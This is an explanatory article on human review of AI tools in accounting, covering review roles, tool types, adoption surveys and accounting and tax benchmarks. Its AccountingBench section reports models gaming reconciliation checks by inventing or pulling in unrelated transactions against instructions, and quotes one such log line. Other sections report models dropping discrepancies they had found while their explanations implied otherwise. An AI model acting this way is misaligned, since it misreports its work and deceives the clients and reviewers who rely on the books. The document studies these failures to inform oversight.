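# Human review of AI tools in bookkeeping, tax and audit

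## How accounting work is prepared, reviewed and signed

Human review of AI tools in accounting means that a person checks the software's bookkeeping, tax or audit work before anyone relies on it. Accountants were checking each other's work long before software did any of it. Junior staff draft the work, more experienced staff check it, and someone senior signs it. AI tools are used mostly at the drafting stage, where they assign transactions to accounts, match payments to invoices, fill in tax returns, summarise contracts and pick out unusual entries for auditors to look at.

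### Bookkeeping, tax and audit

Bookkeeping produces the books, a running record of what a business earned, spent, owns and owes, and the reports based on them. Owners and managers rely on these to run the business, and lenders rely on them to decide whether to lend. Monthly reports are often unsigned. A company's directors formally approve its annual accounts, and an outside accountant who compiled them may attach a signed report.

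Tax work produces a return, a statement to the tax authority of income, deductions and tax due. The authority relies on it, and so does the client, who faces the bill and any penalty if it is wrong. The taxpayer signs or approves the return. In the United States a professional who takes payment for the work must usually sign as well. (Confusingly, US tax forms call this person the "paid preparer", even if a colleague or a piece of software did all the preparing.)

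In an audit, an independent accountant examines accounts that somebody else prepared and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, which offers reasonable assurance but not a guarantee. In the United Kingdom, a named partner signs the opinion on the firm's behalf, while in the United States the firm signs in its own name.

### One invoice, from bank feed to audit file

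An imaginary joinery company's financial year ends on 31 December. On 1 October a supplier, Northgate Services, invoices it $12,000 for twelve months of maintenance on its saws. The company pays on 20 October.

The company's ledger, its full set of accounts, works by double entry. Each transaction goes into at least two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in another, so total debits always equal total credits. The Northgate invoice leads to three entries:

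| Date | Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Invoice arrives | Maintenance expense, $12,000 | Owed to suppliers, $12,000 |
| 20 October | Company pays | Owed to suppliers, $12,000 | Bank, $12,000 |
| 31 December | Year-end adjustment | Prepaid expenses, $9,000 | Maintenance expense, $9,000 |

The payment reaches the accounting software through a bank feed, an automatic download of the company's bank transactions. The feed shows a date, an amount and a short description such as "NORTHGATE SVCS". A person or a tool has to recognise that the payment settles an invoice already in the books. If either mistakes it for a new expense, the company records the cost twice. The debits still equal the credits, because double entry only guarantees that the two sides of an entry match.

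The next safeguard is reconciliation, which means matching the books against an independent record and explaining every difference. A bank reconciliation would expose a payment that somebody forgot to record or entered twice. It would miss the doubled expense, because the bank and the ledger both show a single payment. Comparing the ledger with the supplier statement from Northgate would catch the mistake, because the ledger would show $12,000 still owing and the statement would show no balance due.

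The close is the work of completing and checking the books at the end of each month or year. By 31 December the company has used three months of maintenance, worth $3,000. The other $9,000 belongs to next year, and the third entry in the table moves it there. The bank feed doesn't show that this adjustment is needed, so somebody has to notice the dates on the invoice. If nobody does, the year's profit will be $9,000 too low, even though the books still balance.

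An accountant prepares the tax return from the closed books, then adjusts the figures where tax rules differ. A small business that files its taxes on a cash basis may be able to deduct the whole $12,000 in the year it pays, whatever the accounts show. If Northgate's engineer had also fitted a new motor, the accountant would have to decide whether this was a repair or an improvement, which the bank feed would not show. The business can deduct a repair at once, but many tax systems spread the cost of an improvement over several years.

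If the company is audited, the auditor may select this invoice for testing. She reads the invoice and the contract, traces the payment to the bank statement and recalculates the $9,000. She then writes a working paper, which records what she did, the evidence she used and what she concluded. The usual test of a working paper is whether an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow the work, the findings and the judgements, according to RSM (2026), an international accounting network. If an AI tool was used, RSM wants the file to show which tool it was, what data went in, what came out and how a competent person evaluated the result. RSM warns that too many firms leave out this evaluation.

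A $9,000 error matters if it is material, meaning large or important enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, or $50,000 for a company with $1 million in pre-tax profit. One missed prepayment of $9,000 is well below that threshold, but six in the same direction total $54,000 and exceed it. This is a particular concern with software, because a tool that misreads one annual contract may misread all of them. A small payment can also be material because of who received it, such as a director's private company.

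### Preparer, reviewer and signatory

The preparer is the person or tool that produces the first version of a piece of work. For the Northgate invoice, the preparer chooses the accounts and identifies the prepayment. A good human preparer also documents the work for the next person, perhaps with a note that the contract runs to 30 September and a copy of the page that shows the date.

The reviewer checks the work before anyone relies on it, but seldom redoes all of it. She compares this year's maintenance cost with last year's, closely examines large or unusual entries, and follows up the preparer's queries. She mainly adds experience and knowledge of the client. For example, she may know that the company sold two of its saws in June and wonder why the maintenance bill has not fallen.

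The signatory is the professional who signs or takes formal responsibility for the return, the accounts or the audit opinion. They decide whether the work as a whole is good enough to sign off, and are accountable for it under law and professional rules if it is not. In a one-person practice, the same accountant may prepare, review and sign the work, while a large audit has several layers of review beneath the partner who signs.

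Preparation, review and sign-off depend on what each person knows about the person before them. A trainee who is unsure will often say so, and a reviewer learns which trainee is careless with dates. Software gives fewer of these signals, and the reviewer sometimes does not know it was used. RSM argues that reviewers must know where a team used AI so that they know where to direct their questions. Yet Insightful Accountant's *Thomson Reuters study finds Governance needs to catch up to AI-adoption* reports that 35.4% of tax and audit respondents admitted at least occasionally using AI tools their organisation had not authorised. Those respondents have an obvious reason not to mention this use in the working papers.

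### Four kinds of tool

AI tools work in very different ways, and the useful distinction for a reviewer is how much of the work she can see. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, breaks such systems down into components in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Four of the types the guidance describes cover most of the tools accountants encounter.

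Accounting software has used fixed rules for decades, though strictly speaking they are not AI. For example, a rule might record every payment to a supplier called Northgate in the maintenance account. The reviewer can read the rule and predict its result, which is the same every time she runs it. She can also see why it makes a mistake, such as recording new machinery as maintenance because Northgate has started selling machinery to the company.

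A classifier learns from past transactions and assigns new ones to categories. Some also give a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The reviewer sees "maintenance, 0.95" but no reasons. If the scores are well calibrated, about 95 in every 100 items with that score are correct, so a firm that accepts 2,000 of them without review should expect about 100 errors and won't know which items are wrong. The firm can find out whether the scores are calibrated only by comparing them with answers that accountants have checked.

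**Language models** generate text in response to a request, such as a draft memo, a summary of a lease or an answer to a tax question. The reviewer sees fluent prose and perhaps an explanation, but the model generated the explanation in the same way as the answer. The FRC cautions that some models sound confident when they are wrong. Tools can be designed to make their output easier to check. In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm uses a tool to summarise a client's board minutes. The tool first splits the minutes into labelled passages, and the firm instructs the model to cite a passage for everything it includes. An auditor can then look up each statement, but she still has to go back to the minutes to find out what the model left out.

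An AI agent carries out several steps towards a goal without a human instruction for each one. Intuit sells agents for accounting, payments, payroll and sales tax inside its QuickBooks bookkeeping software. In October 2026 the software company Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced agents that it says prepare individual tax returns from client documents and the previous year's data, and flag what needs review. An agent may interpret the goal, plan the work and combine the results of several steps. If it misinterprets the goal, the mistake can affect every later step, and the agent can still produce a complete, tidy-looking return.

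The FRC distinguishes review, which is checking a tool's final output, from oversight, which is checking or authorising an agent's steps before it has finished. Oversight happens at control points, which are defined moments when the agent must stop for a person's check or permission. The FRC uses "human in the loop" to mean anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it is in use.

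One product may combine all four kinds. An agent that prepares a return might use a classifier to sort expenses, a language model to read the client's letters and an ordinary calculator to do the sums. The FRC recommends using a calculator for this, since language models are often poor at arithmetic. A reviewer who knows how the parts fit together can check whether the right figures went into the sums instead of redoing the arithmetic.

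### How widely accountants use them

Most accountants in recent surveys use AI in some form, but the figures vary widely. The surveys come from Intuit, Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and Caseware, which all sell software to accountants.

Intuit surveyed 725 US accounting and bookkeeping professionals in May 2026. *The 2026 Accountant Technology Survey* (Cytron, 2026) reports that 88% used AI for at least one client service, most often data entry and processing. Cytron, who works in public relations, urges firms to go further. Much of the current use was shallow, since only 30% said AI was fully embedded as their default way of working, while 54% used it when it seemed helpful. The 30% is a better guide than the 88% to how many accountants regularly have AI output to check.

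Surveys that count organisations give lower figures than surveys that count people. Cytron describes the 88% as about the same as in 2025, yet Accountancy Today's *AI adoption quadruples among tax and accounting firms in past year* put adoption at 41% of firms in 2025, based on a Wolters Kluwer survey of more than 2,700 professionals in several regions. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that 40% of organisations used generative AI, which produces text and other content, up from 22% a year earlier. It surveyed 1,514 people in law, tax, corporate risk and government in October and November 2025. Thomson Reuters supplied the contact lists and screened out people unfamiliar with AI, which if anything would raise the figure. Among the tax and accounting respondents who used generative AI, 69% used it for tax research and 53% for preparing returns. Thomson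 Reuters' next survey, of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April 2026, counted individuals and found that 74% used AI tools several times a week, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap Between AI* (2026). That sample also mixes accountants with lawyers and others.

The figures for AI agents are even harder to reconcile. In the late-2025 Thomson Reuters survey, 15% of respondents said their organisation used them. Wolters Kluwer surveyed 746 people in US accounting in June and July 2026, and 68% said they were using agentic AI, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告：美国会计行业 AI 采用率高，但技术整合成熟度不足* (2026). Some of the gap may be real growth, and some comes from asking different people a different question. Confusion over the term probably also contributes, since Thomson Reuters found that some of its respondents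 mixed up agents with generative AI in general. The 68% is therefore weak evidence that two-thirds of US accountants hand multi-step work to software.

Support for human checking of AI is strong but far from universal. The research company IDC surveyed 1,005 senior decision-makers in six countries for Caseware, which sells audit software. *Human validation essential as practitioners embrace AI* (McNamara, 2026) reports that 66% had AI in their strategy, in use or at least in a pilot, and 64% agreed that professional judgement should always require human validation. Firms' written rules lag behind this support. In November 2026 Wolters Kluwer published results from more than 2,600 professionals worldwide, in which 36% of firms had a written AI policy and another 44% gave general guidance. Among firms with either a policy or guidance, 57% required professional review of all AI-generated technical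 output, or a little under half of all firms.

### The basis for relying on a tool

A rule that a person must check everything doesn't specify how closely to look. Redoing all of a tool's work removes most of the benefit of using it, but a quick glance before approval adds little. The FRC leaves the balance to professional judgement. How much confidence an auditor needs in an output depends on its use. That confidence can come from the tool's design, the firm's own testing, staff training and review, and strong evidence from one source can justify doing less of another. A wrong code on the Northgate invoice does little harm in an October management report, where someone can still correct it at the close. The same error in a signed tax return is a false statement to the authorities. When may a professional rely on a tool's output for each such use, and on what basis?

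## Errors AI tools make in bookkeeping

An accounting error is a difference between what the books show and what they should show, given the facts available at the time and the accounting rules the business follows. If the joinery company reasonably expected in December that a customer would pay, its December books were not in error just because the customer went bankrupt the following summer. They would have been in error if the bankruptcy notice had arrived before the company closed them. Some accounting questions have more than one defensible answer, but in most bookkeeping mistakes the amount, account or month is plainly wrong, or the entry is missing.

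### Errors the books expose and errors they hide

Double entry and reconciliation catch some mistakes without an expert's help. Accounting software rejects an entry with £450 on one side and £540 on the other. If a tool records a £450 payment as £540 on both sides, the entry balances, but the bank reconciliation then shows a £90 difference that somebody has to explain.

Many other errors leave total debits equal to total credits. Accounting courses teach a standard list of them:

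- An error of omission leaves a transaction out altogether, such as a supplier's invoice that nobody entered.
- An error of commission uses the wrong account of the right type, such as another supplier's account for Northgate's invoice.
- An error of principle uses the wrong type of account, such as an expense account for something the business will own for years.
- An error of original entry puts the same wrong amount on both sides.
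- A complete reversal swaps the debit and the credit.
- Compensating errors cancel out, as when rent is £200 too high and wages are £200 too low.

A bank reconciliation exposes a wrong amount or a reversal if the entry involves cash, but not an unpaid invoice missing from the books, a payment in the wrong expense account or a cost in the wrong year. An AI tool that posts through ordinary accounting software can't post an unbalanced entry, so the errors it leaves are mostly of these kinds.

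An error of principle can do a lot of damage even though the entry balances. Suppose the joinery company buys a saw for £12,000 on the first day of its financial year and expects to use it for four years, after which it will be worth nothing. The company should record the saw as an asset and charge £3,000 of the cost against profit each year as depreciation. Instead, the tool posts the full £12,000 to repairs, perhaps because the seller's previous bills were all for repairs. The entry balances and the bank account reconciles, as they did with the doubled Northgate expense.

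| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £12,000 |
| Charge in the books | £12,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £12,000 |
| Effect on profit before tax | £9,000 too low | £3,000 too high | £3,000 too high | £3,000 too high | None |
| Effect on assets at year end | £9,000 too low | £6,000 too low | £3,000 too low | None | |

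Total profit over the four years is correct, but the profit reported for each year is wrong. Between the first and second years, profit appears to improve by £12,000 more than it really did. The error is especially hard for a reviewer to find in the later years, because the only mistake is a missing depreciation charge and none of the recorded transactions are wrong. She could catch the error in the first year by asking why repairs had risen so much, or by checking the company's list of equipment against what is in the workshop.

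### Five kinds of faulty output

The FRC's guidance for auditors sorts faulty output from language models into five kinds, based on what is wrong with the information rather than on its effect on the ledger, as in the textbook list. These kinds apply just as well to bookkeeping. The examples below are from the imaginary joinery company, and each could produce an entry that balances.

| Kind of output | Meaning | Bookkeeping example | How a person could find it |
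|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model fabricates information | The tool has no invoice for a £640 card payment and describes it as "timber, invoice 2217", which doesn't exist | Ask for the invoice |
| Omission | Information that belongs in the output is missing | The tool leaves December's electricity out of the December books because the bill came in January | Look through January's bills for December costs |
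| Distortion | The output misrepresents meaning, emphasis or implications | A supplier writes that it may refund £2,000 after an inspection, and the tool records £2,000 as owed to the company | Read the letter |
| Faulty reasoning | The conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The tool correctly reads that an invoice covers twelve months, then charges all of it to this year because the company has paid it | Compare the contract dates with the entry |
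| Inconsistency | The output conflicts with itself or, for no good reason, with earlier output | The tool records the same software subscription as office costs in May and computer equipment in June | Compare one month with the next |

These kinds of error overlap. The tool might have posted the saw to the repairs account because of faulty reasoning about what counts as a repair, or because of a distorted reading of the invoice. The correction to the ledger is the same either way, but a firm that wants to stop the error recurring needs to know the cause.

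The FRC traces all five kinds to limits in how language models work. A model reproduces statistical patterns in language without truly understanding them. It learns from training data that may be out of date or incomplete. It can learn only a finite number of patterns and take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit on text matters a good deal in bookkeeping, because a year's ledger may run to many thousands of lines and the one relevant contract may be in a different file.

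People and other software can also cause errors in an AI tool's output. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who uploads last year's memo as background, unaware that some of it no longer applies. A bookkeeper could do the same with an old list of suppliers. Software that converts a scanned invoice into text can misread a digit, and the language model may then process the wrong figure without making any error of its own.

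### How an early error spreads

Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so an error stays in the books until someone corrects it, and it can cause new errors. Suppose a customer of the joinery company pays a £5,000 invoice in January and the tool records the payment as a new sale. January's sales are now £5,000 too high, and the customer still appears to owe £5,000. In February the customer receives and pays another £5,000 invoice. The tool matches this payment to January's invoice, the oldest one that still appears unpaid, so February's invoice now looks unpaid. The same mismatch can happen every month.

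The bank account reconciles throughout. At the end of the year somebody may decide the customer will never pay the outstanding £5,000 and write it off as a bad debt. Profit for the year is then correct, because the false loss cancels the false sale, but sales and bad debts are each £5,000 too high. The company may also have stopped giving credit to a customer who always paid on time.

Tools that learn from past entries can also repeat earlier errors. Once the £12,000 saw is in the ledger as a repair, a tool that looks up earlier transactions with the same supplier may record the next machine as a repair too, and each copy makes the wrong treatment look more established.

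An AI agent can also pass errors from one step to the next within a single job. The FRC uses the term "amplification risk" for small errors from one component that grow as that component or others process them further. It also warns that information can become distorted as it passes through several components, even when each works as it should. For example, one step might shorten a contract to "annual maintenance, £12,000", which is a fair summary but leaves out the dates the next step needs to split the cost between two years.

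### A year of real books: AccountingBench

In July 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, a test of how well language models perform when later work builds on their own earlier entries. The models had to close the books of a real software company, with millions of dollars in revenue, for each month of a year. Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA, the US professional qualification).

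The company's records came from its payment processor, corporate cards, payroll system and bank. Members of the team described the rest of the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. Each model started with the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions to show how the company recorded them. It could search the data, write and run programs, and create new tools. The team cleared the model's working memory every month but let it look up its previous decisions and notes.

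After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a CPA's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Claude 4 and Grok 4, the best performers, stayed close to the CPA's balances for the first few months, then became less accurate as more data came in.

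The Penrose team attributed the good start to clean opening balances and to similar past transactions whose treatment the models could copy. Some early mistakes were ordinary misclassifications. For example, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription, when the company counted hosting as a direct cost of providing its service. Later the models faced discrepancies they could not resolve, including a bank account whose opening balance in the books differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. They then tended either to do nothing or to make one pass through the data without removing duplicates. The resulting wrong balances made the next month even harder. Claude would also stop using a tool for the rest of a session after the tool had failed two or three times, even when Claude had worked out how to fix the fault.

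Penrose checked that the models' balances reconciled, and some models passed these checks by making up transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to close the gap. One participant in the discussion quoted from a model's log: "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The team had explicitly told the models not to do this, which reduced the behaviour at first, but it came back later in the runs. Team members thought the errors looked less like simple hallucination than like reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended work.

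Human bookkeepers force reconciliations too, as another participant pointed out, and accountants call the resulting entry a plug. A plug labeled "unexplained difference" lets the next person see that the difference is unresolved, while an invented sale or an unrelated payment hides it. A reconciliation is supposed to be evidence that the books are right, and it loses most of its value if the preparer can create entries just to make it work. A reviewer therefore needs to see which entries the tool posted during the reconciliation and what document supports each one.

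AccountingBench covered one company. The team ran each test three times and charted only the run with the best final accuracy, so a typical run was presumably worse. But the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how errors build up than of how often today's tools make them. In a Hacker News post, one of its makers called the early accuracy promising and suggested that further training might let models replace people in this work.

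### Right entry, wrong document

An AI tool's bookkeeping for a real company can only be checked against another accountant's work, which may itself contain errors. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using imaginary businesses. The researchers wrote the business scenarios and accounting policies by hand, and a program used them to generate bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents. The same program calculated the correct ledger, so the researchers knew the right answer to the penny.

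In the main test, six language models each received 710 bundles. For 480 of them, the model had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce a balance sheet, which lists what a business owns and owes. The other 230 each contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice whose lines didn't add up to its total. The right response was to identify the contradiction and produce no balance sheet.

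The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Software can easily fix some of the errors. When the researchers used an ordinary ledger program to add up each model's journal entries, the result was often much better. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheets were correct in only 6.7% of cases, but its entries led to a correct one in 47.3%. For three other models, the gap was 26 to 31 percentage points.

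Citing the right evidence was harder. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations lowered that figure by only 1.4 points. The scoring required the complete list of documents to match, so the 52% probably includes entries that cited the right invoice but left out a supporting contract. Even so, a reviewer could not use such citations as proof. She would have to open each cited document and, if it showed a different transaction, search for the right one. Otherwise a correct figure would go into the file with the wrong evidence, and an auditor might later be unable to trace it.

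Tumpati and colleagues then tried telling the models when their sums were wrong. A program added up the entries, compared the totals with the model's balance sheet and reported any differences, for example that the model had given current assets as $48,500 when its own entries came to $51,300. The model could then revise its work once. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three families of models. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at spotting contradictory documents. The check seems to have pushed these models towards producing numbers that agree, even when they should have reported that the documents contradicted each other.

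FinBalance used clean documents and explicit accounting policies, so real work should be harder in that respect. The six models tested, including GPT-5 on a low-effort setting and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available when the paper came out in June 2026.

### Stronger models on month-end work

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models in July 2026. The test came from Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks, and the finance software company Ramp. Its 160 tasks were set in ten fictional companies, each at a month-end, with spreadsheets, PDFs and an accounting system for the models to search. The 42 accountants who wrote and solved the tasks had a median of eleven years' experience. The tasks are private, so AI developers cannot train models on the answers. Ramp has its own AI accounting product, which the researchers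 did not test.

Every task has a checklist of what a correct answer must contain, with about 14 items on average. A second language model marks the answers against this checklist, and in a trial its marks matched those of human experts on 97.1% of items. The main score is the average share of items a model gets right over three attempts. Claude Fable 5 came first with 56.4%, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%.

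| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Explaining changes and differences from budget | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

Schedules and accruals were hardest for all three. An accrual records a cost before the bill arrives, and a schedule is a supporting table, such as one spreading the Northgate contract over twelve months. As with the Northgate prepayment, the preparer has to work out from other documents that an entry is needed.

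The researchers examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three leading models. Reasoning failures accounted for 79% of Claude Fable 5's low-scoring attempts, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 failed because the model could not operate the software. Typically a model found the right files and calculated some of the right figures, then applied the wrong rule. Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular purpose, because it treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission. In seven cases a model worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes the same pattern, in which a model identifies a discrepancy and then leaves it out of the final journal entry. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation could easily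 believe that it had dealt with the problem.

In one published practice task, an AI model had to review a law firm's books for errors like the saw in the repairs account. The firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract attorneys as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 missed this error and met 11 of the 24 items on the checklist. The result matters to firms that hope to use one AI tool to check another, because the model was acting as the reviewer and the error would never show up in the books themselves.

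### Right once or right every time

An average of 56.4% does not mean that a model completed 56.4% of the tasks. An answer that meets 13 of 14 items scores 93% for that task, but if the missing item is the amount of the journal entry, the books will still be wrong. Benchek and colleagues therefore also counted fully correct answers. Each model attempted every task eight times, and the researchers calculated two rates:

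- Pass@8 is the share of tasks that a model gets completely right at least once in eight attempts.
- Pass^8 is the share that it gets completely right in all eight.

A tool's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.99%. The chance that all eight attempts succeed is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A seller could therefore describe the tool as almost certain to find the answer, even though it has about a 94% chance of getting at least one of the eight attempts wrong.

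In APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest Pass@8 (the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts), at 21.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest Pass^8 (the share solved in all eight attempts), at 2.6%, or roughly four tasks in 160. For 93 of the tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt.

For bookkeeping, the second rate is usually more relevant. One good answer in eight is useful only if someone can identify it, and identifying it requires doing much of the work. Firms also repeat the same jobs every month. If a tool had a 70% chance of closing each month correctly, it would have a 1.4% chance of closing all twelve correctly. It would need about a 94% chance each month to have an even chance of getting the whole year right.

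These calculations hold only if attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A model may misread a contract the same way every time. Running a tool twice and comparing the answers can reveal errors that vary between runs, but two matching answers may both be wrong.

The APEX-Accounting scores are probably lower than the same models would get on an ordinary month's work. The researchers chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly, so the easy entries that fill much of a bookkeeper's day are under-represented. Scores also depend on how much is spent on computing. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with at most $1 of computing per task and 55.2% with up to $50, at an average cost of $32.36 per attempt. Muse Spark 1.1 came within four points of the higher score for $5.25. A firm that buys a product built on a well-known model may not know how much computing the seller allows for each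 task.

### How results differ by type of task

DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, has published the most frequent updates. Its test has 101 short questions, with 12 or 13 in each of eight categories. In one example, from Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, the model must name the account for a $450 payment to Staples, and the answer is something like "office supplies". Answers get no partial credit. Chun (2026) explains in *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* that models work without real company records and carry nothing over from one question to the next.

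Claude Opus 4.7 led the Accounting AI Benchmark in April 2026 with 79.2% overall, according to DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). It scored 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but 50% on month-end close, a category with only 12 questions. A month earlier, Ignacio Brasca, the engineer who built the test, told Accounting Today that a model could score 92% on classification and only 30–40% on journal entries. He said models with good arithmetic often scored above 90% on bank reconciliation, while others failed because they invented intermediate steps or left out deposits that had not yet reached the bank.

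Schedules and accruals were also the weakest area in APEX-Accounting. Choosing an account for a stationery purchase takes one document and a familiar rule, while closing a month requires the preparer to bring together contracts, past entries and future bills, and to notice what is missing. A firm that trusts a tool to choose accounts therefore has little reason to assume it can close a month.

Newer models have raised the top score. DualEntry had tested 42 models by late August, and Abaza (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, ranked Grok 4.5 first with 84.2%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 followed with 83.2%, a difference of one correct answer on the 101-question test. Newer versions did not always score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 72.3%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 80.2%.

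Other figures are a reason to be cautious about comparisons over time. Opus 4.6 scored only 38.6% in the earlier table in DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026). A released model would not normally double its score on the same questions, so the test conditions probably changed. GPT-4 scored 19.8% in that table but 39.8% in a guest article by Chun, DualEntry's chief financial officer. The rise in the top score from 66.0% in March to 84.2% in August may therefore partly reflect changes to the test.

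DualEntry also has a commercial reason to publish results that make general-purpose models look unreliable. It sells accounting software with built-in checks, and it argues that companies need to use these models inside such software. Chun is open about the connection and recommends that buyers ask any seller for error rates on each type of task. This sensible advice also applies to DualEntry's own product, since the benchmark scores are for other companies' models.

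### What the benchmarks leave out

A bookkeeper who has worked for a client for years knows that "NORTHGATE SVCS" is the maintenance firm and that the owner sometimes pays for family holidays with the company card. Most benchmarks give a model far less context. AccountingBench came closest, with eight months of real history. *Finch*, a benchmark of finance and accounting work, uses 172 workflows from real organisations, including the spreadsheets and emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. Such records have the mess that invented companies' records lack, but even a large archive doesn't include what the staff knew and never wrote down.

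Most tests also leave out some of the checks in commercial software, which can block duplicate invoices, prevent changes to closed months and restrict an AI tool to the client's own list of accounts. Digits, another seller of AI accounting software, found that this last restriction reduced wrongly coded transactions, according to Public Accountant.

Such checks help more with some errors than with others. In FinBalance, a simple comparison of totals repaired many of the balance sheets. APEX-Accounting also ran eight of the models inside a more elaborate system modelled on Ramp's, but the average score rose by only 1.2 points. That system managed how the models used tools and divided up work, but it could not determine whether a programme director was entitled to release a donor's money. Software checks are therefore most promising for duplicates, sums and invalid accounts, and much less so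 for entries that are valid in form but record the transaction incorrectly.

The tests also leave out human correction. Benchek and colleagues excluded every task that needed a person's help, and acknowledge that this leaves out knowing when to ask a question, a skill accountants use constantly. A tool that stopped to ask whether the £12,000 was for a repair or a new saw might do badly on a test that requires a finished answer, yet be safer to use than one that guessed. In practice, a bookkeeper would also notice some errors and correct them before they reached the next month. The errors that grew out of control in AccountingBench show what can happen when nobody steps in all year.

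These scores rarely reflect the size of an error either. A £6 train fare posted to the wrong account and a £12,000 saw posted to the repairs account may each count as one error. A firm testing a tool on its own clients' books would do better to record the amount of every error and the accounts it affects, as well as the number of errors.

Few of the tests measure how often people make the same mistakes. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* compares models with outsourced accountants on 2,000 transactions from four businesses, using an independent panel of accountants to decide the right answers. The best general-purpose models did better than the outsourced accountants. However, Digits has an interest in the result because it also entered its own product, and the test covered only classification, where models tend to do best. In Digits' earlier test, on 17,792 transactions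 from more than 100 small businesses, no general-purpose model reached 70% accuracy. If the newer result holds up elsewhere, a firm may be able to have people check fewer routine codings and spend the time on accruals, prepayments and large purchases.

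## Errors AI tools make in tax work

A bookkeeping error that isn't caught when the books are closed usually ends up in the tax return. The preparer then adds facts that the books don't contain, such as where a client's children lived, and applies rules that change from year to year. If a filed return is found to be wrong, the taxpayer must amend it and may owe interest and a penalty.

### Four tasks in preparing a return

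Preparing a return means collecting the facts, finding the law, applying the law to the facts and calculating the tax. A tool may be good at one of these and poor at another, so each task needs its own check.

| Task | Example of an error | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the facts | The tool copies last year's answer that a client's son lives with her, but he has moved out | Compare the return with the source documents and ask the client what has changed |
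| Finding the law | The tool uses a deduction that Congress has since increased | Open the official source and confirm that it covers the right year |
| Applying the law | The tool knows the son moved out in April but still treats him as her dependant | List each condition in the rule beside the fact that meets it |
| Calculating the tax | The tool uses a percentage formula where the return requires a printed table | Run the same figures through conventional tax software |

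A check on a later task can't catch an error in an earlier one. If the son's address is wrong, recalculating the tax will produce the same wrong answer.

### TaxCalcBench in July 2025

Column Tax, a US tax software company, published an early test of the calculation task. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the facts about 51 invented taxpayers and asked for each one's 2024 federal return. The cases were fairly simple, covering wages, self-employment, investment income and common credits but not state income tax. The models received every fact they needed, already sorted and labelled, so they did not have to read documents or ask questions.

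The researchers compared the most important lines of the main tax form, Form 1040, with the output of a conventional tax engine, which is software in which programmers have written out the tax rules. Tax specialists wrote the test cases and the engine verified the answers, so the engine scores 100% by definition.

Each model ran every case four times at each of five settings for how much reasoning it could do. The table gives each model's best result on each measure.

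| Model | Returns entirely correct | Returns with every line within $5 | Lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Even the best model got fewer than a third of the returns entirely right, although about four-fifths of its lines were correct. Later lines of a return build on earlier ones, so a single mistake often spoiled the whole return. The models were also inconsistent, and the share of returns they got right on every attempt fell as the number of attempts rose.

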